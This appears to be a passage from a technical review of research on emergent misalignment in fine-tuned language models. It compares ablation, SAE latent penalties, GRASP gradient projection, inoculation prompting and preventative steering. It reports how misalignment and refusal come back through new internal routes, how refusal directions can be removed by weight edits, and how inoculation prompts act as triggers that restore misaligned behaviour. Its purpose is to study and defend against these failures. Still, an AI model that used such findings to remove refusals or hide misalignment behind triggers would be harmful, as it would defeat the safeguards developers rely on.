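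2. *Test whether the latents affect behaviour.* They steered the original model along each latent's direction to see whether this induced misalignment, and steered the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether this repaired it. They shortlisted up to 40 latents from each group by adding the two effects.

3. *Compare the latents at their best strength.* A latent that needs a strong push may look effective only because the push ruins the text. For each shortlisted latent, they therefore tried a range of strengths and used the largest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They ranked the latents by their effects at that strength and took the top 20.

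They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these latents. Let *K*⁺ be the chosen latents whose activity rose during the first fine-tuning and *K*⁻ those whose activity fell. Let z_k be the activity of latent *k* in the model during training, and z_k⁰ its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. For each token of the training answers, the penalty is

Σ_{k in K⁺} max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² + Σ_{k in K⁻} max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)²

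The total loss is the ordinary training loss plus λ times this penalty averaged over tokens. The penalty is one-sided, so if a latent in *K*⁺ has an activity of 2 in the original model, an activity of 2.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, while an activity of 1.5 adds nothing.

After one pass through the training data without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of test prompts. With λ = 1,000, the rate was 21% and incoherence hardly changed. With λ = 100,000, misalignment was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Much of this incoherence seems to come from the later layers adapting to the constrained activations. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the 20th, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its original level.

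The 20 latents came from financial advice alone, but penalising them also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data. Averaged over six domains, with λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% and incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points. The models gave the bad advice they were trained to give only 4.14% less often, in relative terms, but Nadaf's ablation eliminated both the narrow and the broad behaviour.

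Both the choice and the number of latents mattered. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, reduced it only partly. Misalignment dropped sharply when the set grew from 10 latents to 13, yet penalising only the three added latents did little. This fits the example with two directions, in which the persona still produces most of the behaviour when one direction is blocked.

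### Misalignment returns with more training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs, which is only about 185 optimiser steps at their batch size of 64.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents did not become active again on the training answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that renewed activity in these latents does not explain the return. This is reasonable but not certain, since the penalty covers only the training answers and they measured misalignment on other prompts. They considered three explanations:

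- *Drifting features.* Fine-tuning changes what the latents represent, so the penalty no longer targets the right thing.
- *Incomplete coverage.* The layers up to the 20th carry misalignment along other directions at layer 20, which the 20 latents do not cover.
- *Bypass in later layers.* Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty does not directly affect, learn to produce misalignment themselves.

The SAE still reconstructed layer-20 activations accurately during the longer training. This is only weak evidence against drift, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if the model has come to use individual latents differently. Steering the new model with the original 20 latents would test for drift more directly.

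The test for a bypass was stronger. The researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training, and misalignment still returned. Misalignment can therefore return without changes in these later layers, although such changes could contribute when the layers are not frozen.

They also used activation patching, which replaces activations in one model with those from another model on the same text. In one experiment, they patched the original model's activations into the misaligned model one layer at a time, only while it processed the prompt. Patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. In a second experiment, they replaced the layer-20 activation of every token the model generated. None of the answers were misaligned or incoherent, and 2% were refusals, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights.

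The second experiment shows that the signal for misalignment is already present by layer 20, but it can't identify which direction carries the signal because it replaces the whole activation.

The researchers repeated the three-stage search on the model in which misalignment had returned, to look for other directions. They found 20 latents that could still induce and repair misalignment. Their average score for the two effects combined was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original latents in the first misaligned model. So other directions at the same layer could control the behaviour, though less strongly.

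Finally, they penalised 100 latents drawn from the original search and the new one. This led to less misalignment than penalising the original 20 at every epoch and penalty strength they compared. They favour incomplete coverage as the explanation, and the results from the frozen layers, the patching and the new latents all fit it.

The result with 100 latents may be due to the set being five times larger rather than to the new latents. The one-epoch experiments had already shown that larger sets suppress more misalignment, and that the source of the latents made little difference between sets of the same size. A control with 100 latents from the original search alone would show whether the new latents helped.

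### A failed penalty and constraints on the weights

Penalising changes in a model's activations along a single direction has failed in a similar way. Chen and colleagues, who proposed preventative steering, also tried this penalty with a persona vector, the direction for a personality trait. According to Nadaf, it failed because training led the model to represent the trait along what Chen and colleagues call "alternative directions in the activation space". He suggests that superposition may explain both this failure and the return of misalignment in BLOCK-EM. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, so many directions could carry part of a trait. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ustaomeroglu and Qu offer this explanation.

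Nadaf's own projection still prevented almost all misalignment after two epochs of training on risky financial advice. The ablated model gave misaligned answers 0.024% of the time, compared with 25.3% for a model trained without ablation. It gave none when tested at each quarter of the first epoch, so the ablation had not merely delayed the misalignment until late in that epoch.

He also tried restricting the weight changes instead of the activations. In one experiment, he removed the component along the persona subspace from every gradient update to the matrices that write to the residual stream. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The persona subspace contains only a tiny part of the weight changes that cause misalignment, so the restriction still allowed almost all of them.

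In another experiment, he blocked the eight directions that the published misaligned models share, which fine-tuning does use heavily. This reduced the share of new weight changes along those directions to about chance level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Training had produced nearly the same behaviour through weight changes in other directions.

### Forcing a model to build new refusal directions

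Rerouting can also be useful. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, wanted refusal of harmful requests to survive when part of the mechanism behind it fails. In an ordinary chat model, ablating one direction is often enough to stop most refusals. They therefore trained models to refuse while blocking every refusal direction they had found so far:

1. Search for a refusal direction by gradient descent, as Wollschläger and colleagues did.
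2. Add the direction to a list.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while ablating the subspace that the listed directions span, at every layer and token. In the same round, train it to stay close to the original model on 4,700 harmless requests, with no ablation.
4. Repeat the search on the updated model. They ran ten rounds.

Step 3 succeeded, so ablating a direction at every layer is not enough to prevent a model from relearning a behaviour. The researchers tested this result in Llama-3-8B in two ways.

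The first test added each of the ten directions separately while the model answered harmless requests. Five of them reduced its compliance rate to below 80%, and three reduced it to below 10%. Several directions can therefore each trigger refusal on their own.

The second test ablated the directions cumulatively while the model answered harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers was 0% with no ablation and only 1% with all ten directions ablated. For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained a version in which each round ablated only the newest direction. This version also had several directions that triggered refusal when added, but ablating all ten raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Training kept relying on the older directions when they remained available.

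The cumulative test shows that the model has at least one way to refuse outside the ten listed directions, but not that each of the ten would be enough by itself. The method's requirement for a new direction is also very weak. A direction of length 1 qualifies if the part of it outside the span of the earlier ones is longer than 0.00001, so two listed directions could be almost identical. The tests on the model's behaviour are better evidence that the directions are independent.

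The later directions are harder to interpret. On harmful requests, the model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with each of the first five directions, two to three times the similarity on harmless requests. The similarity with the last five was about 0. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may have learned in the later rounds to encode refusal nonlinearly, which a search for single directions would miss.

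Fel and colleagues found evidence of nonlinear encoding when they trained models with penalties and rewards based on internal representations. They report that under such training a concept can move to a different direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in relationships between coordinates that no linear probe can detect, as in the earlier example with four clusters. In most of their settings, a new linear probe fitted after training could find the concept again. It is therefore worth repeating the search after training, though this will not find every new route.

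### Refusal returns after a weight edit

After a developer removes a direction from a model's weights and releases the model, someone else may fine-tune it for an unrelated purpose. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested what happens to refusal in this situation. They edited the matrices that write to the residual stream in five models, removing the refusal direction completely in three and partly in two. They then updated all the weights in one of two ways.

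In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce a general set of answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scored the models' own answers and gave low scores to harmful ones. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
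|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal behaviour in every model, although only about one example in a thousand contained a refusal. To check whether it had simply reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues computed

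ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖)

where *d* is the refusal direction and the three matrices are the weights after fine-tuning, after the edit and before it. The ratio is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if the weights write as strongly along *d* as they originally did. Its average was 0.004. The small change along *d* also had little in common with the original weights there, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071.

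Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works around the edit instead of undoing it. This is probably right, but the ratio compares only the sizes of weights. A small weight change could still write a useful signal along *d* if it responds specifically to harmful requests. Ablating *d* from the fine-tuned model's activations would distinguish these cases, since refusals that use another route should continue.

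The researchers attribute the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the strength of the signal for refusal. A written refusal specifies which tokens the model should produce, whereas a low score only marks an answer as bad. However, the two methods also used different data and settings, and supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps, compared with about 420 for reinforcement learning. The researchers caution against treating the difference as an effect of the training method.

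Their other experiment only partly supports the explanation. They edited the same models to give shorter answers, and the supervised data contained few examples that directly opposed shorter answers. The three Llama models kept giving shorter answers, but Qwen lost about 70% of the effect and SOLAR lost all of it, so fine-tuning can undo an edit even when nothing in the data obviously favors undoing it.

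### Why ablation held in one case

The strength of the training signal explains some of the differences between these experiments. Coalson and Hong trained directly on refusals, so a model could lower its loss on the harmful requests only by finding another way to refuse. In Nadaf's experiment and BLOCK-EM, no training example rewarded misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The persona lowered the loss only by helping the model give bad financial advice, so if the model can learn to give such advice some other way, rebuilding the persona does less to lower the loss.

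But the training signal was similar in Nadaf's experiment and BLOCK-EM, and only BLOCK-EM's protection failed. The number of epochs does not explain the difference either, because both experiments tested two epochs of training on bad financial advice. (Misalignment also returned by the second epoch in the labelled-probe run described in the next section.) Nadaf's two-epoch result comes from 700 answers, and his ablation might still fail with longer training, which he did not test.

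Blocking a concept at more layers does not guarantee success either. Nadaf ablated the persona at three of 48 layers, while Coalson and Hong ablated refusal at every layer and it still returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest trying more layers in BLOCK-EM. This might help there, because the patching experiments place the source of the returning misalignment at or before the one layer the penalty covered.

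The best remaining explanation is that Nadaf used a projection and BLOCK-EM used a penalty, a distinction he draws himself. But the experiments also used different models, and Nadaf's directions came from the original model, while the BLOCK-EM latents came from the changes in one fine-tuned model. A fair comparison would apply a projection and a penalty to the same directions in the same model.

The model may also have learned another route to the bad advice that Nadaf's tests could not detect, because he switched the ablation off before measuring anything. Suppose the original model's component along the persona direction is on the careful side and contributes −0.9 to its tendency to give bad advice. During training, the ablation sets that contribution to 0, and the model learns another route that contributes 1. Switching the ablation off restores the −0.9, so the total is only 0.1, and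 the model would seem not to have learned the bad advice.

This would also explain why the narrow behaviour disappeared. The training loss, or a test with the ablation left on, would show whether it happened. Coalson and Hong kept the ablation on when they tested their models, which let them see that the models had learned another route to refusal.

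## Leaving the concept in place and blocking new reliance on it

Ablation removes a concept even where the model should use it. A model that writes biographies needs gender to choose pronouns, and one that reviews code for a security team needs some idea of what an attacker would want. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore argue that developers should remove the spurious correlation and leave the concept in place. This means preventing fine-tuning from adding a new link between the concept and the task, while preserving how the original model used the concept.

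They also object that ablation usually requires labels for the concept, and researchers can't label a side effect they haven't thought of. Emergent misalignment, for example, surprised the researchers who discovered it.

Blocking new reliance is a narrower aim than ablation's. It leaves in place reliance that existed before fine-tuning, such as the hiring bias Karvonen and Marks found in released chat models. The concept also stays available, so a prompt can still lead the model to use it.

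### How GRASP works

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call their method GRASP, for gradient projection of associated spurious patterns. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each component measures how far the matrix's input extends along the direction vᵢ and writes that amount, multiplied by σᵢ, along the direction uᵢ. The method has three stages:

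1. *Fine-tune as usual.* Train the model on the dataset with LoRA and let it learn the shortcut.

2. *Extract the largest component.* For every matrix that LoRA changed, compute u₁ and v₁. Keep these directions and discard the fine-tuned weights.

3. *Fine-tune the original model again.* At every step, remove the component along u₁v₁ᵀ from each matrix's gradient *g*:

g′ = g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0), and the gradient has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). GRASP changes the 3 to 0 and leaves the other entries alone, so the top-left weight keeps its original value. If that value is 0.4, the matrix still outputs 0.4 along u₁ for each unit of input along v₁. Ablating u₁ from the output would reduce this to 0.

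However, the 1 beside the 3 remains, so training can make the model write along u₁ in response to the other input. GRASP blocks only one link between an input and an output, not everything the matrix writes along u₁.

Some of the blocked component can also leak back into the weight change. The AdamW optimiser rescales each coordinate of the gradient, and LoRA trains two factors whose product is the weight change, so the update does not follow the projected gradient exactly. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured this leakage in the 196 LoRA matrices of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The blocked component averaged 72% of the size of the weight change after ordinary fine-tuning. After GRASP, it averaged 1.5% and never exceeded 6.1%.

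### When the largest component is the spurious one

The method works only if the largest component represents the persona rather than the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the largest component does represent the persona under three assumptions. They split the gradient from training example *i* into sᵢ + tᵢ, where sᵢ pushes the model towards the spurious factor and tᵢ is everything else.

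1. *The factor is coherent.* Every example pushes towards it in the same way, so sᵢ = αᵢ u_S v_Sᵀ. Only the strength αᵢ varies. It is always positive and has mean ᾱ.

2. *The task is complex.* The task part is tᵢ = μ + ξᵢ. The average μ is spread about evenly over *r* components, as it might be if insecure code involves many kinds of flaw, so no component is larger than ‖μ‖/√r. The rest, ξᵢ, is independent noise with mean zero and a typical size of at most τ.

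3. *The correlation is surprising.* The strength ᾱ is much larger than ‖μ‖ and than τ/√N, where *N* is the number of examples. The reasoning is that the original model can already write code but does not expect every programmer to hide flaws on purpose, and surprising text produces larger gradients.

The first theorem states how closely u₁ and v₁ match the true directions:

|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

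The left side is 1 for a perfect match. The proof uses the fact that the largest singular value of ΔW is the maximum of uᵀΔWv over all unit vectors u and v. The spurious pair gives a value of about Nᾱ, and the average task gradient can add at most N‖μ‖/√r to the value for any pair, so the pair that gives the maximum must be close to the spurious pair.

More data reduces the last term but not the middle one. If ᾱ is five times ‖μ‖ and *r* is 16, the bound is 0.9 before accounting for noise. If ᾱ equals ‖μ‖ and *r* is 4, the bound is 0, which is uninformative because the left side can't be negative. In general, the bound is uninformative whenever ᾱ is at most 2‖μ‖/√r.

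By the second theorem, GRASP removes all of the spurious part of later gradients except a fraction of order ‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) + 1/√N, and it removes at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the task part. If the task part has 16 equal components, removing one takes away a component a quarter as long as the whole but leaves 97% of the original length.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard the empty case as a strength, because the theorem then doesn't imply that a spurious factor has been found. But the algorithm still runs, because every weight change has a largest component, and when the correlation is not surprising, that component may correspond to the task itself.

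They recommend inspecting the component and checking for a gap after the largest singular value. On average, the largest value was 2.3 times the second in their medical experiment and 2.8 times in their political one, while each later value was only 1.1 to 1.4 times the next. If the gap instead comes after the *k*th value in many matrices, an extended version of GRASP removes the *k* largest components. But a gap shows only that some components dominate, and a simple task could also produce one. Comparing the gap with one from a harmless dataset on the same task would be more informative.

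The first assumption also rules out rerouting, because it gives the persona only one input-output pair in each matrix. The theorems therefore can't show whether training will create another route.

There is some evidence against the third assumption. Nadaf compared the first optimiser steps on insecure code and on its educational version, and found that their effects in pushing the model towards misaligned answers correlated at 0.99 across groups of test prompts. These effects should differ more if a malicious persona dominated the gradient. However, he used a different model and measured only one effect of the gradient.

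### Insecure code, medical advice and political drift

In the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code. They compared GRASP with a version that uses labels. The label-based version computes the difference between the average activations on answers that a judge rated misaligned and on those rated aligned, then projects that direction out of the gradient.

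| | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Labelled probe, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled probe, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled probe, misalignment rose from 1.0% to 9.8% of all answers between the first and second epochs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model found new directions for the persona. The model also learned much more of the task in the second epoch, so the low rate after one epoch may partly reflect how little it had learned. Limited learning does not explain GRASP's result, because after three epochs the GRASP model had nearly the full task score and still gave no misaligned answers. It also did better on both measures than concept ablation fine-tuning.

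GRASP may do better than the labelled probe because its singular vectors describe how fine-tuning changed each of the 448 LoRA matrices to produce the persona. That is closer to the information needed to constrain the gradient than a difference in activations, which describes a model that already has the persona.

The zeros come from 800 answers to only eight questions. When Dubiński and colleagues reworded the standard questions to resemble the training data, they found misalignment that the original wording had missed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not run this test. They also did not test GRASP with random components, so some of its effect could come from constraining the weights, regardless of which components are used.

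The second experiment was the one on bad medical advice, in which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested ablation. GRASP lowered misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from roughly 22 answers to 4, and adherence to the training style stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Ablation during training left more misalignment (1.3%) but raised adherence to 2.85. Ablation at generation time left less misalignment (0.3%), but the model properly answered only 33% of the medical questions.

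The third experiment used Reddit posts about personal finance. GPT-4o classified their political slant, and the training set combined 2,385 right-leaning posts with 1,022 neutral ones. The researchers then measured the probability of right-leaning answers on topics such as immigration and gun control. A judge scored the financial substance of answers to money questions from 0 to 5.

| | Right-leaning answers | Financial substance |
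|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Ablation at generation time | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 39.7% | 0.99 |

GRASP removed more than half of the political drift and had the best financial score of the fine-tuned models. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take this as support for removing the correlation instead of the concept. But fine-tuning on Reddit posts made the model's financial answers much worse, so a method that made the model learn less from the posts would both reduce the drift and raise the financial score. To test whether GRASP does more than that, one could stop ordinary fine-tuning when its political drift matches GRASP's and compare the financial scores.

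### Why a similar projection had no effect

Nadaf's two constraints on the weight changes, described earlier, barely reduced misalignment. The main difference from GRASP is how the researchers chose the directions.

| | GRASP | Nadaf, persona subspace | Nadaf, shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | Weight change from an earlier run on the same data | Original model's activations under reckless and careful instructions | Weight changes of three published misaligned models |
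| Blocked in each matrix | One input-output pair | All writing to up to 12 directions | All writing to 8 directions |
| Matrices per layer | All seven that LoRA changes | Two that write to the residual stream | Two that write to the residual stream |
| Share of an ordinary weight change | About 60% (medical model) | 0.3% | 17% |
| Misaligned answers | 2.7% → 0.5% (medical model) | 26.7% → 26.6% | 22.6% → 20.9% |

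Blocking a subspace that contains only 0.3% of the weight change barely restricts training, yet ablating the same subspace from the activations prevented all misalignment. Both results could occur if fine-tuning strengthens some other signal that a later layer's original weights already convert into the persona. Removing the persona from the activations would then block its effect, but no weight change would need to write along the persona direction.

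However, training within the subspace can still produce misalignment. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside it, 11.5% of answers were still misaligned, although the model learned much less of the narrow task.

The eight shared directions account for 17% of the weight change, yet blocking them had little effect on the answers, so the share of the weight change can't be the whole explanation. Nadaf also measured how much more probable convincing villain dialogue and similar text were than a refusal. This margin was 9.31 nats after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.56 with eight random directions blocked, and 3.50 with the eight shared directions blocked. The constraint therefore reduced the model's ability to portray bad characters more than it reduced its misalignment.

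GRASP may work better because its directions come from the same model and data, it pairs outputs with inputs, or it covers more matrices. It also had less misalignment to prevent in the medical experiment. Running GRASP on Nadaf's model and financial data would show whether it can prevent misalignment when more than a quarter of the answers are affected.

### Shortcuts in the smallest components

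Sun and Troitskii fine-tune all the weights, then decompose the change in each matrix. To reduce shortcuts, they discard the smaller components rather than the largest ones. This requires no further training.

They tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and on four datasets of toxic comments, entailment, paraphrases and fact-checking. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found a setting that lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it. The gap shrank by 23% to 68%, and the best settings kept 5% to 20% of the components.

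Keeping the smallest components instead made accuracy on toxic comments collapse faster than the gap narrowed. Keeping random components gave results in between. So on that dataset, the largest components seem to encode the task and the smallest seem to encode the shortcut, the reverse of what GRASP assumes.

The tasks could explain the difference. Suppose the spurious factor has strength 1 and the task has total strength 2. If the task is spread evenly over 16 components, each has strength 0.5, so the spurious factor is the largest component. If the task has only one component, its strength is 2, so the spurious factor is the second largest.

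The persona behind insecure code is present in every example, and the task involves many kinds of flaws. By contrast, word overlap predicts entailment only some of the time, and the task is to choose among three labels. GRASP's second and third assumptions probably both fail for word overlap, and the method would likely keep the model from learning the task.

The film reviews with a perfect marker are an intermediate case. The marker was almost the only thing left for the model to learn, so it should dominate the weight change. Discarding small components did not selectively remove the shortcut. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 87% only as the whole weight change shrank and the model returned to its original state. One would expect this if the marker occupied the largest components.

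But the training method differs too. Sun and Troitskii also trained LoRA models on the toxic comments, at ranks from 16 to 256, and these kept most of the gap. Sun and Troitskii suggest that a fixed rank forces the task and the shortcut into the same few components, whereas full fine-tuning can leave weaker patterns in the tail. The GRASP experiments all used LoRA. Separating the effects of the task and the training method would require removing the largest and the smallest components from both LoRA and full fine-tunes on the same data.

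Discarding components also moves the model back towards its original state, and Sun and Troitskii can't say how much of the improvement comes from that. Scaling down the whole weight change by a similar amount would be a good control.

The two results make it risky for a developer to remove components without a behavioural test. The singular values looked alike across Sun and Troitskii's datasets, so they can't be used to locate the shortcut. Truncation needs no labels, but Sun and Troitskii chose the best setting by measuring the gap on balanced data, which requires knowing which examples fit the shortcut.

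### Supplying the persona during training

Another way to prevent new reliance is to supply the concept during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. In inoculation prompting, developers add to the training examples a prompt that requests or explains the unwanted behaviour, then leave the prompt out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues found that one system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", substantially lowered emergent misalignment in three settings, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

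The earlier example of vulnerable code, y = t + 3p, shows how this can work. Ordinary fine-tuning reached the target of y = 1 with t = 0.1 for the dedicated circuit and p = 0.3 for the persona shift. If a prompt supplies a persona shift of 0.2, *y* starts at 0.6 and training has to add only 0.4. Training then ends at t = 0.04 and p = 0.12, so the model acquires less than half as much of the persona.

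The example also shows that the model can learn less of the task, since *y* is only 0.4 without the prompt. A real prompt can avoid some of this loss if it supplies the persona but not the skill. An instruction to be evil does not specify where to put a security hole, so the model still has to learn that from the data. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that their general prompt preserves the narrow behaviour because it targets broad malice.

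In preventative steering, Chen and colleagues' method, developers add a vector for the persona to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The amount they add matters. In the example, adding 0.5 to *p* makes *y* start at 1.5, and training then pushes *t* down to −0.05 and *p* to −0.15. Once the vector is removed, the model is further from the persona than it was before fine-tuning, but also less able to write the vulnerable code that the data were meant to teach.

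Nadaf tested how inoculation works at the first optimiser step. He added a framing that made the bad behaviour unsurprising, and so weaker evidence about the speaker, and compared it with a scrambled version of the same length. The real framing reduced how far the step pushed the model towards misaligned answers, and the scrambled version had about a tenth of that effect. The real framing changed the direction of the step as well as its size.

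This supports the idea that the prompt removes part of the reason to learn the persona, but the first training step is a poor predictor of how the finished model will behave. A first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did. Nadaf did not train a model to completion with the framing.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM, their penalty on selected SAE latents, with both methods. They also compared it with steering at generation time and with a penalty on outputs that differ from the original model's. BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than any of the others for a given level of narrow task performance, averaged over six kinds of bad data and a range of strengths.

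The comparison may disadvantage inoculation prompting. The researchers wanted the model to learn the narrow task of giving bad advice, but the version of inoculation prompting they tested explicitly requests the undesired behaviour during training. The prompt may therefore supply some of what the model was meant to learn. BLOCK-EM's main results also come from one epoch of training, and its protection weakened when training continued.

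### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

After inoculation, a model can behave well by default but badly when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on models whose fine-tuning data led them to identify as Hitler. In the inoculation prompt, they told the model to answer personal questions as a famous person from the 20th century might.

Without a system prompt, none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so in 90% of answers, and slight paraphrases of the prompt also produced high rates. Without a system prompt, 2% of the inoculated models' answers were misaligned, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. Some other prompts raised the inoculated models' misalignment rate to 13%.

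In a related experiment with a different inoculation prompt, even a seemingly benign instruction to act as an "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless) language model significantly increased misalignment. A developer therefore can't prevent the problem just by not reusing the exact training prompt.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts' activations with those of the inoculation prompt to predict which prompts will bring the behaviour back. Prompts with closer activations brought it back more strongly. Comparing activations predicted this better than comparing the text alone, which may help explain why a prompt with different wording can act as a trigger.

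The problem also affects a variant that builds the inoculation prompt around a newly learned token. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every tested prompt that contained the token raised misalignment. Negated prompts and prompts that replaced the token with English synonyms often brought out the misalignment too, though its strength varied widely between training runs. The model's behaviour depended more on the token's presence than on the meaning of the sentence around it.

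These models have learned to rely on the concept under certain conditions. That is better than relying on it everywhere, but a test without any system prompt can make partial protection look complete. The same test would be worth running on GRASP, which also leaves the original persona in place.

### Side effects of preventative steering

Persona vectors can affect more than the trait they represent. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. They added the matching persona vector during training at strengths from 0 to 3 and removed it for testing. They measured both the trait and attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

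| Model | Trait | Trait expression at strength 3 | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

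Fine-tuning without steering raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. With steering, expression was still high in most cases. It should have stayed near its original level if the vector supplied everything the model would otherwise learn, so one vector at one layer seems to supply only part of the trait.

The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. Training on the hallucination data seems to weaken refusal, and adding the vector may counteract this. If the vector also makes the model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests, adding it during training would reduce how much the model learns to comply from the data.

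Standard checks would have missed these changes. Coherence held steady or rose slightly, and accuracy on the MMLU exam questions varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths. A single safety benchmark would not have been enough either. For sycophancy in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench ended where it started, harmful answers on a second benchmark fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe requests on a third rose from 42% to 59%.

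Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not test a random vector for comparison. Drake and Eberstadt had found that steering along a random direction during training can lower misalignment, so some of the change in refusals may be unrelated to the persona.
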